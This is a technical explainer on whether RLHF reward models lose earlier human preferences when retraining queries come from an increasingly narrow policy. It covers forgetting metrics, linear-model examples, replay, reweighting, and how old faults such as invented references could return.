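# Do reward models forget earlier human preferences as training queries narrow?

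## How reward models are retrained while the policy changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it has been a standard stage in training language models since ChatGPT. The system being trained is called the *policy*. When the policy is a language model, it answers a prompt piece by piece, sampling each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The pair is a *preference query*, and the person's choice is its label. Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could compare, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the labels, and then train the policy to write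 answers that the reward model scores highly.

The policy's answers change as it trains, and a reward model trained on the old answers may misjudge the new ones. Developers therefore often collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain the reward model. But if the new queries come only from the current policy, they may no longer include the mistakes that the first labels covered, and the retrained reward model may rank those mistakes less accurately than the old one did. The policy could then start making them again.

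### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into a single number. To get from numbers to preferences, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

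If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If they chose B, the update raises B's score relative to A's.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the gap between two answers' scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on the method. Two reward models from different rounds can therefore give the same answer very different scores and still agree on every comparison, so a drop in an answer's raw score is no evidence of forgetting. Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the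 higher score to the answer that people chose, avoids this problem but doesn't measure the size of the gap. If the gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the ranking is still correct and accuracy stays the same, but the predicted probability that people prefer A falls from 73% to 52%, and the policy gains only a tenth as much reward for producing A instead of B.

### One round, then another

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the loop step by step. The first round starts from a policy that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks one. (In their simulations a *gold reward model*, much larger than the reward models under study, stands in for the person.) The reward model trains on these labelled pairs. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to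 raise its score, minus a penalty for moving away from where it started:

training reward = score − β × log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting policy gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the two policies, which gives the *KL penalty* its name. An answer that has become a hundred times as likely receives a penalty of 4.6β. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), which makes this penalty 0.23. Wolf and colleagues chose 0.0001, which makes it less than a thousandth and, on a similar scale of scores, hardly restrains the policy. The penalty acts only on the policy. It can slow the policy's departure from the outputs on which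 the reward model trained, but it does not constrain the reward model during the next retraining.

In the second round, the improved policy writes both answers in every pair. Suppose an assistant initially made up references sometimes. Many first-round pairs compared an answer containing an invented reference with an honest one. People chose the honest answer, and the policy mostly stopped inventing references. Now nearly every pair contains two honest answers, and people choose between them based on clarity or length. The queries rarely compare invented references with honest answers anymore, although people still dislike invented references as much as before.

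Some of this shift is deliberate. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) proposed "iterated online RLHF", which collects comparisons from the best available policy, because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little data. But RLHF tends to lower the policy's entropy (the spread of its output probabilities), which limits the variety of comparisons it can supply. To partly offset this, they collected answers from several snapshots of the policy at once, including some from earlier rounds. The formal version of the loop in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) likewise lets the two answers in a query come from different policies. A team that samples only its latest policy will get narrow queries, but it can also sample other policies.

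### How far the outputs narrow

A query distribution can shift to new outputs without becoming less varied, so narrowing has to be shown separately. Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries of a given post were much more alike, in wording and in meaning, than those of the version trained only on example summaries. Variety per prompt matters here because a preference query compares two answers to the same prompt. Variety across different posts fell much less, and a measure of logical contradiction between summaries showed no real difference. A heavier KL penalty reduced variety further, rather than preserving it as might be expected. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful effect when they applied the same measures to a model for following general instructions, perhaps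 because the measures suit short texts.

Longer answers do show the pattern under a different measure. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts. For a typical prompt, the most common string of ten tokens (words or parts of words) appeared in about 60 of the RLHF model's 100 answers.

It is less clear how much of this comes from preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training and measured how much of the original variety in meaning remained. In the Instruct line, fine-tuning on example answers removed 38% of it. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, removed another 23 percentage points, more than a third of what was left. In the Think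 line, which learned from the worked reasoning of two other models, fine-tuning on example answers removed 62%, and the preference stage removed only 4 points more. The later reinforcement learning used checkable rewards instead of a model of human preferences, and its average effect was small in both lines. So a policy may already be narrow before anyone labels pairs of its outputs.

Model size also seems to affect variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that, on a story-writing test, larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. But some models are too varied for their task, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which reports that fine-tuning on examples can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too low or too high.

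These measurements all compare stages of a single training run. There is less evidence about narrowing that builds up over repeated rounds. Wolf and colleagues found that entropy kept falling when each round continued from the previous round's policy, and they blame this decline for poor results in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting every round from the same fine-tuned policy kept the decline from accumulating.

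### Forgetting as a fall down a column

*Forgetting* here means a fall in the reward model's accuracy on comparisons it earlier ranked correctly, while the human preference has stayed the same. It can be measured with a method from continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks in turn. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) tests the network on every task after each stage of training and records the results in a grid. For a reward model, each round of feedback is treated as a task. Developers hold some comparisons from each round out of training, save a copy of the reward model after each round, and test every copy on every held-out set. The numbers below are invented.

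| Reward model saved after | Accuracy on round 1 comparisons | Accuracy on round 2 comparisons | Accuracy on round 3 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | 74% | 61% | 55% |
| Round 2 | 68% | 72% | 60% |
| Round 3 | 63% | 70% | 71% |

Forgetting is the drop in accuracy down a column, measured from the round in which the reward model first trained on that kind of comparison. Accuracy falls from 74% to 63% on round 1 comparisons, a loss of 11 points, and from 72% to 70% on round 2 comparisons, a loss of 2. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato average these changes into one figure, *backward transfer*, which in this example is (−11 − 2) / 2 = −6.5 points. It can also be positive, since later training sometimes improves performance on earlier tasks.

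With 1,000 held-out comparisons per round, the 2-point fall is about one standard error and may be noise. The 11-point fall is too large to be noise, but it is a net figure, so it can understate how many preferences the reward model lost. The first reward model ranked 740 round 1 comparisons correctly and the last one 630. The last one could, for example, have got 150 of the original 740 wrong and corrected 40 of the first model's errors. Counting the lost preferences requires checking both models on each comparison.

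A reward model's accuracy on different sets of comparisons doesn't show whether it has forgotten anything, because some sets are harder than others. A reward model in the experiments of Kirk and colleagues scored 75.8% on comparisons of Reddit summaries, the kind it had trained on, and 71.6% on comparisons of news summaries. They doubt that this is a real drop, since human judges agree less often about the news summaries. The same caution applies to the best-known figures from an iterated loop. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues reached 74% on comparisons from their earliest models, 70% on comparisons of answers that an earlier reward model had picked out as best, and 67% on comparisons from the online rounds. It is mildly reassuring that accuracy is highest on the oldest comparisons, but without earlier reward models' accuracy on the same comparisons, we can't tell whether it has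 fallen.

### Overwriting, discarding and dilution

What a reward model can lose depends on the weights from which it starts each round and on the comparisons it then sees.

| Starting weights | Training comparisons | Possible route to loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last round's reward model | New ones only | Overwriting |
| A common checkpoint | New ones only | Discarding |
| A common checkpoint | All rounds pooled | Dilution |
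| Last round's reward model | New ones plus some stored old ones | Overwriting, if the stored share is too small to prevent it |

*Overwriting* happens when a team keeps training the existing weights on new comparisons alone. The loss function does not include the old pairs, but the updates change weights that their ranking depends on. *HPSv3++* (2026), which extends a reward model for images to the output of newer image generators, gives this danger as the reason not to fine-tune directly on the new data. Longer training can make it worse. On a series of 20 tasks with rotated handwritten digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured a backward transfer of −8 points after one pass through each task's data and −40 points after five, for a network with no protection against forgetting. Classifying digits is very different from judging answers, but the number of passes varies in reward modelling too.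 Lambert describes one pass as the usual practice, while Wolf and colleagues used five.

*Discarding* happens when the new reward model starts from a shared checkpoint and is trained only on the latest comparisons. The policy then trains against a reward model that ranks the old comparisons less accurately than the previous one did. This affects the policy as forgetting would, although strictly speaking no network has forgotten anything, since the new one was never trained on the old labels.

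If every comparison stays in the pool and each new reward model is trained from scratch, earlier preferences can be *diluted* but not overwritten or discarded. Bai and colleagues worked this way, mixing new comparisons with old and training new reward models each round. Wolf and colleagues compared pooling with using only the latest data and with drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds, in rounds of 1,000 prompts each. After four rounds, a pool still holds all the first-round comparisons, which make up a quarter of the total. An even sample of 1,000 keeps only about 250 of them, so sampling dilutes the earlier comparisons and also discards some.

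Of these arrangements, pooling should cause the least forgetting, at least when the network is large enough to fit old and new comparisons together. In a related test, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, then raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

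### Losses that only look like forgetting

A reward model can do badly on kinds of comparisons it never learned. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) attribute many errors to feedback that covers only a tiny part of what a language model might write, which leaves the reward model to assign wrong scores elsewhere. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on helpfulness comparisons alone, accuracy on harmlessness comparisons was far below the 50% expected by chance. Low accuracy late in a project is therefore evidence of forgetting only if accuracy on the same kind of comparisons was higher earlier.

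A reward model's accuracy on old labels may also drop because the preferences it is trained on have changed. If a company tells its labellers to favour short answers where they used to favour thorough ones, a good reward model should start to disagree with the old labels. To rule this out, researchers have to ask current labellers to judge the old pairs again. Simulations with a fixed gold reward model avoid the problem because the standard of judgement stays the same.

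Forgetting by the policy is the hardest case to separate from forgetting by the reward model. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five reasoning tasks in turn, and performance on earlier tasks fell. Each task had a fixed reward and no reward model was involved, so the forgetting was in the policy. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes substantially less forgetting in the policy than training on examples does. The two findings are compatible, because the smaller amount of forgetting can still be large. Luo and colleagues add that older benchmarks may make retention look easy, because a model may already have been trained on similar material.

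They also explain why the usual KL penalty does not help. It compares the new policy with the old one on prompts from the current task, but the damage occurs on prompts from earlier tasks. They prove that the average reward lost on an earlier task is at most B√(HD/2), where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token, measured on the earlier task's prompts and the old policy's answers to them. A small divergence on current prompts therefore does not guarantee a small loss on earlier tasks unless the two sets of prompts are much alike. Because the policy can regress in this way, the return of an old fault is weak evidence that the reward model is to blame. For instance, a regression that Meta reported in training its Llama 2 chat model could have arisen in the policy.

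### What a decisive test would measure

A complete accuracy table, with fresh human judgements of the old pairs, would show whether a reward model had forgotten. To show that narrow queries were the cause, an experimenter would have to retrain the same reward model twice, once on queries from the current policy alone and once on queries from a broad mix of policies, with the same number of comparisons and the same amount of training each time. If accuracy on the old comparisons fell equally in both cases, the cause would be further training itself. Bai and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two reward models, one trained on about 44,000 comparisons from their early models and the other on an equally large set drawn evenly from early and later models. Crowdworkers preferred the policy that came from the mixed set. But no reward model in that experiment was trained on the newest comparisons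 alone, and crowdworkers' preferences between policies do not show how either reward model ranked the older pairs.

Testing whether the reward model's forgetting affects the policy's behaviour requires a further experiment. Two copies of one policy would train with the same prompts and the same KL penalty, one against the old reward model and the other against the new. If an old fault came back only under the new reward model, forgetting by the policy could not explain the difference. This experiment could still miss forgetting in the reward model, because a policy that has stopped making a mistake produces few examples of it for the reward model to misjudge. The relearning test freezes the reward model and uses it to train a new policy from scratch. This produces more of those examples, because an untrained policy makes all the early mistakes again.

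## What theory predicts when the queries narrow

A reward model with only two weights can lose a preference it had learned. Suppose it scores an answer by a weighted sum of the answer's detail and repetition. People value detail and dislike repetition, and their preferences match a weight of 1 on detail and −2.5 on repetition. The gap between two answers' scores then depends only on how much the answers differ in each feature.

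### One new comparison reverses an old one

In the first comparison, answer A has one unit more detail than answer B and the same repetition, so the feature difference is (1, 0) and the true score gap is 1. In the second, answer C has 0.6 units more detail than answer D, but also 0.8 units more repetition. The feature difference is (0.6, 0.8) and the true score gap is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2.5 = −1.4, so people usually prefer D. Assume that training fits these gaps by least squares and continues until the model matches the current comparison's gap exactly.

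Training on the first comparison moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The predicted gap between A and B is now 1, which gives A a 73% chance of winning. For the second comparison, these weights predict a gap of 0.6, which is 2 too high. Gradient descent can change the weights only along the feature difference of the pair it is training on, so it adds −2 × (0.6, 0.8) and arrives at (−0.2, −1.6). This corrects the second gap, but it also changes the gap between A and B to −0.2 and lowers A's chance of winning to 45%. The model now favors B, although the human preference for A has not changed.

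The second comparison alone does not show whether people rejected C for its detail or for its repetition, so training lowers both weights. The first comparison would resolve this, but it is no longer in the data. Fitting both comparisons leaves only one solution, the true weights (1, −2.5).

Real reward models train on people's choices rather than on score gaps. If many people label each pair, the result is the same, because about 20% choose C and the Bradley-Terry loss is therefore lowest when the gap is −1.4. Its updates also move the weights along the difference between C's and D's features. If the only label is a single vote for D, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the weights keep moving and the result depends on how long training lasts. When the reward model gives D a 74% chance of winning, A and B have equal scores, and any further training reverses their order.

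### Which comparisons interfere

When both feature differences have length 1, as they do here, the damage follows a simple formula:

change in the first gap = cos θ × correction to the second gap

Here θ is the angle between the two feature differences. In the example, θ is about 53°, its cosine is 0.6 and the correction is −2, so the first gap changes by −1.2.

If the differences are orthogonal, the cosine is zero and there is no damage. For example, a second comparison with difference (0, 1), between answers that differ only in repetition, would have left the weight on detail unchanged. If the differences are parallel, the cosine is 1, but there is also no damage because training on the first comparison has already corrected the second gap. In between, the correction grows with the sine of the angle while the cosine shrinks, and the damage is greatest at 45°.

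*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. A linear model learns a series of tasks one at a time, fitting each perfectly without revisiting earlier data. The labels have no noise, and a single set of weights can fit every task. When a task contains many examples, the single angle becomes a set of "principal angles" between the directions that two tasks cover. Training on the second task preserves the model's fit to the first, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°.

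Under this condition, if the new queries cover only some of the directions that the old ones covered, all the angles are 0° and further training does no damage. The reward model already ranks the new pairs correctly, so its weights don't change. Overwriting in this setting requires new queries that mix something already learned with something new, as the second comparison mixed detail with repetition. A fresh reward model trained only on the narrower queries would still lack the preferences they don't cover, because that loss comes from discarding.

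It is uncertain how well this analysis carries over to neural networks. It applies most directly when a team freezes the language model inside a reward model and retrains only the final layer. When the whole network trains, the features change too. Evron and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which large networks forgot little when tasks were either very similar or very distinct, as their theorem would suggest. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, derives upper bounds on forgetting for a wider class of convex problems, and these bounds never fall as tasks become less similar. An upper bound can rise while actual forgetting falls, so the two theories do not contradict each other. But in the 2026 paper's experiments, actual forgetting also rose as the last task shared fewer classes with the first. Training on very different queries may therefore still make a neural reward model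 forget earlier preferences.

### Gradual drift and return visits

A policy usually changes over several rounds, and gradual change can do more damage than a sudden jump. The first fit gave the weights (1, 0). Jumping from there straight to a comparison with difference (0, 1) gives the true weights without any forgetting. If the queries instead get there in ten steps of 9°, with training only on the latest comparison at each step, the final weights are about (−1.21, −2.5) and A's chance of beating B is 23%. Each small step removes very little of the remaining error in the weights and turns the rest towards the direction of the first comparison.

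Evron and colleagues use a similar construction to show how bad forgetting can get. They measure forgetting as the average squared error over all tasks seen so far, scaled so that the maximum is 1. For k tasks, each visited once, the worst case comes within a constant times 1/√k of that maximum. In their sequence, which they chose to be as harmful as possible, neighbouring tasks are similar but most of the earlier ones are nearly orthogonal to the last. Nobody has shown that human feedback follows such a sequence. But in a loop that queries only its latest policy, consecutive rounds are also alike, and old kinds of comparison may never return.

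Training on earlier tasks again reverses much of the forgetting. In the original example, training once more on A and B and then on C and D brings the weights to about (0.57, −2.18), and A's chance of beating B recovers to 64%. When tasks recur in random order, Evron and colleagues proved that expected forgetting falls at least as fast as 1/k after k rounds of training. Their bound also grows with the number of weights, which makes it useless for a large network. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* removed that dependence, but with a much slower rate of 1/k^¼. Extending a slightly earlier result by Dereziński and Dong, Schliserman and Koren (2026) proved a 1/k rate without the dependence in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*. A hundred times as many rounds now cut the bound by a factor of 100, compared with about three at the slower rate.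 But all these guarantees require the old tasks to recur, which may not happen unless developers deliberately bring them back, for example by replay.

### Where replay falls short

Replaying only a few old comparisons can increase forgetting. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and Ren (2026), in *Replay can provably increase forgetting*, proved that this can happen in linear regression even without noise, and that forgetting can go up and down as the number of replayed examples grows. A reward model with three features shows one way this can happen. Suppose the weights on detail and accuracy are already correct, but the weight on repetition is 0 when it should be −1. A new comparison has a feature difference of (0.7, 0.5, 0.5). Training on it alone moves the weight on detail 0.35 away from its correct value and the weight on accuracy 0.25 away. If a replayed pair keeps the weight on detail fixed, the whole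 correction falls on the other two weights, and the error in the weight on accuracy doubles to 0.5. The total squared error in the two old weights is then 0.25, compared with 0.19 without replay.

Replaying all earlier data would prevent forgetting if there were no noise. With noise, a model can forget an earlier task even under full replay if the accumulated noise of later tasks outweighs the earlier task's signal, according to *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026). Learning the tasks with the strongest signal first can help prevent this.

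A harder limit appears when the reward model is too simple to represent the preferences. Suppose the true reward for an answer of x hundred words is −(x − 5)², so that 500 words is ideal. The early policy writes answers of 100 to 300 words, and people prefer the longer of any two. The later policy writes answers of 600 to 800 words, and people prefer the shorter. Suppose also that the reward model can only multiply length by a constant, so its scores form a straight line when plotted against length.

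A line trained on the late pairs slopes downwards and misranks every early pair. Replay cannot fix this, because a line that slopes upwards misranks every late pair instead. With equal numbers of matching early and late pairs, and labels that always favour the better answer, the best slope is zero. The reward model then gives every pair a 50% prediction and ranks neither answer above the other, but no other slope is more accurate overall.

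The outcome also depends on what the labels record. Suppose they record the size of each score gap, and training fits those gaps by least squares, using all pairs among lengths 1, 2 and 3 and all pairs among 6, 7 and 8. The early gaps are larger, so the fitted slope is +1. The reward model then keeps the old preferences but misranks every pair of the current policy's answers.

Adding a term in x² to the reward model removes the conflict, because the model can then represent the true reward exactly. The late pairs alone are enough to recover it. The true reward falls by 3 from 600 to 700 words and by 5 from 700 to 800, and only one curve of this form fits both figures. However, if noise made the second fall look like 3, the best fit would be a straight line sloping downwards, which would misrank every early pair again. A flexible enough reward model can in principle rank outputs that its training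 data no longer cover, but small errors in the data can make those rankings wrong.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley-Terry loss equals, apart from a constant factor and an added constant, the average KL divergence between people's choice probabilities and the reward model's. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the reward model can represent the preferences, the best fit matches them exactly on the pairs that people compared, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for other pairs. If the reward model can't represent the preferences, the best fit is a compromise that gives more weight to pairs that appear more often.

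### Reweighting old comparisons for the current policy

Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the inputs change but the rule that labels them does not. A *misspecified* model, such as the straight line, is one that cannot represent the rule. Covariate shift harms these models most because their best approximation of the rule differs from one region of inputs to another.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to a reward model trained once, on pairs of answers written by the starting policy. They assume that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human preferences everywhere. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the reward model is no longer the best available one for the answers it scores, and more labels on the starting policy's answers would not fix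 this.

They could collect new comparisons from the current policy, but their method reuses the old ones. It retrains the reward model on the original labelled pairs and multiplies the loss on each pair by

weight = [p(A) / p₀(A)] × [p(B) / p₀(B)]

where p and p₀ are, as in the KL penalty, an answer's probabilities under the current and the starting policy. If the current policy is twice as likely to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times. People's choice between two answers does not depend on which policy wrote them, so the labels remain valid. With unlimited data, this weighted training would give the same reward model as training on newly labelled pairs from the current policy.

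With limited data, a few pairs with very large weights can dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4WR + WC√(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

Here W is the largest weight, C the largest possible loss on a pair, N the number of pairs, and R a measure of the reward model's flexibility that shrinks as N grows. If W doubles, keeping the second term the same takes four times as many pairs. Long answers make W very large. If each token in two 106-token answers became 5% more likely, the pair's weight would be about 31,000.

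For this reason, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights heavily in their language-model experiments. They modify the ratio so that it cannot exceed 10, then raise it to the power 0.001. By that formula, no pair can have a weight above 1.0023, and a pair that has become a trillion times less likely still has a weight of 0.97. This is very close to ordinary training on the old data.

They used the full weights in a small experiment where each output was a point in a plane and the reward had many peaks and valleys. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to represent the whole reward surface. Its accuracy on the current policy's outputs soon fell as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining with the weights made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three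 stages.

In the language-model experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs. Each stage trained the policy on 100,000 samples. Between stages, Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model, reset part of the reinforcement learning algorithm and made the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty. The table gives the share of answers that the gold reward model preferred to the dataset's reference answers.

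| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

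The first row averages three runs and the others come from one run each. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4% after three stages. The method increased training time by about a fifth.

The policies clearly improved, but reweighting was probably not the main cause. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, standard RLHF reached 59.6%. Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so retraining the reward model added between 1 and 4 points. The two-stage result had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over the three runs in the table's first row. A small contribution is expected when the weights are nearly equal.

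These experiments do not measure the reward model's accuracy on older outputs. In theory, the full weights could reduce it, because the method fits the current policy's outputs, possibly at the expense of outputs the policy no longer produces. If the original data in the straight-line example contained both short and long answers, and the policy now wrote only long ones, reweighting would turn the slope negative and misrank the short ones. The old pairs would still be in the training set, but with weights near zero they would have almost no effect. This loss of accuracy matters little while the policy avoids those outputs, but it avoids them partly because of the reward model's scores.

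### When one score per answer is not enough

A more flexible reward model would solve the problem of the straight line, but some preferences do not fit any single scale of scores. Suppose that a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

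In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use an example like this one and prove that the best-fitting rewards for such preferences depend on the policy that wrote the answers. This holds even with unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The best Bradley-Terry fit is only guaranteed to match each answer's *average* chance of winning against the policy's own answers. When the policy's mix of answers changes, those averages change, and so do the scores.

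The next table shows this calculation for the three answers in two cases. The policy writes C 80% of the time in one case and 5% in the other, and both times it splits the rest equally between A and B.

| Comparison | People who agree | Prediction when C is common | Prediction when C is rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 67% | 28% | 64% |
| B beats C | 67% | 62% | 43% |
| C beats A | 67% | 62% | 43% |

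While C is common, the reward model ranks both comparisons involving C correctly but gets A against B wrong. Once C is rare, the policy produces the pair A and B most often, and a reward model retrained on its current answers ranks that pair correctly but gets both comparisons involving C wrong. This happens even though the labels are accurate, the data is unlimited and people's preferences haven't changed.

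Munos and colleagues prove in general that if the best Bradley-Terry fit for one policy gets any choice probability wrong, some other policy that can write the same answers has different best-fitting rewards. In the proof, they take a pair with a wrong prediction and make one of its answers more common. The old scores then no longer give the other answer the correct average probability of being chosen, so they cannot be the best fit for the new policy. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds the same dependence when preferences are weak, where the fitted scores are a compromise weighted by how often each pair appears. In one example, the answer that people would choose on careful reflection scores lower than another.

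The dependence disappears under fairly strict conditions. The preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the reward model must be able to represent them, there must be enough labels, and both policies must produce all the answers in question at least occasionally. Narrowing the queries puts the last condition at risk first.

Munos and colleagues conclude that each round of RLHF requires relearning the reward model completely. This conclusion is stronger than their theorem, which shows that the best-fitting rewards can change but not that they change much. They instead propose a preference model, which takes both answers as input and predicts the choice directly. It can represent the cycle in the example, and with unlimited data its best fit does not depend on how often each pair appears. They acknowledge that with limited data its accuracy still depends on which comparisons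 people have labelled. Training on new comparisons could also overwrite what the preference model learned from earlier ones. Their experiments on summaries compare the resulting policies and do not test whether either kind of model retains earlier preferences.

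## How lost accuracy could bring old faults back

A reward model can forget old comparisons without changing how the policy behaves. Suppose the reward model for the assistant that used to invent references gives 2 to its current answers, 1 to the honest answers from round 1, and 0.5 to the round 1 answers with invented references, and retraining raises that last score to 1.2. The reward model now misranks the round 1 comparisons, but the current answers still score highest, so going back to the old fault would lower the policy's reward. For the fault to return, answers with invented references have to score close to or above the current answers. The policy also has to produce the fault often enough for training to reinforce it, and the KL penalty must not prevent this.

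Old faults could also return without any drop in accuracy on old comparisons. Round 1 comparisons pair one early answer with another, so they don't show how early answers score against current ones. If retraining added 2 to the score of every early answer, accuracy on round 1 comparisons would stay the same. But the early honest answers would rise from 1 to 3, and the policy could go back to writing them, along with any faults that later rounds had corrected.

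### When the KL penalty holds a fault back

The effect of the penalty depends on which policy it uses as its reference. With enough training, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β), where p₀ is its probability under the reference policy and r is its score. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, base their analysis on this formula. If all faulty answers have one score and all honest answers another, it gives

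odds of the fault = odds under the reference policy × exp((r(fault) − r(honest)) / β)

The table applies this with β = 0.05. The original policy invents references in 20% of its answers and last round's policy in 0.1%.

| Score of honest answers minus score of faulty ones | Fault rate if the reference is the original policy | Fault rate if the reference is last round's policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
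| 1 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| −0.1 | 65% | 0.7% |
| −0.5 | almost 100% | 96% |

If the penalty is measured against the original policy, it pulls the policy back towards the original's faults. Invented references can then return even while the reward model still ranks them below honest answers, because a score gap of 0.1 is too small to counter that pull. If the penalty is measured against last round's policy, it resists the fault, although a large enough error in the reward model still overcomes it. With the β of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, a score advantage of 0.001 for invented references would raise the fault rate to 96%.

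These figures assume unlimited training. In practice, reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers the policy has sampled. If the policy invents a reference once in a million answers, a training stage of 100,000 samples has about a 10% chance of containing one. A high score for the fault then has little direct effect. The policy could still start inventing references gradually, for example by citing sources more and more vaguely, if each step scores slightly higher than the last.

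### Restarting the policy each round

Some developers restart the policy from its original checkpoint in every round and train it against the latest reward model. In the example, the restarted policy would produce about 20,000 faulty answers in its first 100,000 samples if its behaviour did not change, while a policy continued from the previous round would produce about 100. Training against the latest reward model therefore has to repeat every earlier correction. If that reward model gives honest and faulty answers the same score, the restarted policy will continue to invent references 20% of the time.

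Wolf and colleagues nevertheless found that restarting was the most robust choice overall, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Restarting also makes the cause of a regression easier to identify. A restarted policy cannot have forgotten anything in earlier rounds, because it did not go through them. If it ends the round with a fault that training with the same settings had removed from an earlier policy, the reward model is the most likely cause.

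### Self-correction or a cycle

When a fault returns in the policy's answers, it also reappears in the queries. If both answers in a pair come from the current policy and a share p of its answers are faulty, then 2p(1 − p) of the pairs compare a faulty answer with an honest one. In a round of 1,000 pairs, that is about 2 pairs when the fault rate is 0.1% and 320 when it is 20%. People still dislike invented references, so a serious relapse produces many labels against them, and the next reward model can learn the preference again. The relapse should then last about one round, though users will see it if developers release that round's policy.

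Wu and colleagues prove a result that supports this optimistic view. In their algorithm, the policy always follows the current best estimate of people's preferences, with no bonus for exploring answers whose quality is uncertain. The total shortfall from the best possible policy still grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. But the algorithm trains on every comparison collected so far, and the proof requires that the model can represent people's true preferences. The algorithm also draws one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from the original policy, so early faults keep appearing in the queries and people compare them directly with current answers. The theorem does not cover a loop that draws both answers from the latest policy. Its bound also contains a factor of exp(1/β), about 485 million when β is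 0.05.

If developers discard old comparisons, self-correction can become a cycle in which a fault is repeatedly removed and then returns. Suppose they train a new reward model in each round on only the latest comparisons, and restart the policy from its original checkpoint. In round 1 the labels penalise invented references, and the policy stops producing them. The round 2 queries therefore contain almost none, so the new reward model doesn't learn to penalise them, and the restarted policy keeps its original fault rate of 20%. Invented references then reappear in the round 3 queries, where they are penalised, and the policy stops producing them again. The fault returns in every even round, although nobody's preferences have changed. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds would break this cycle.

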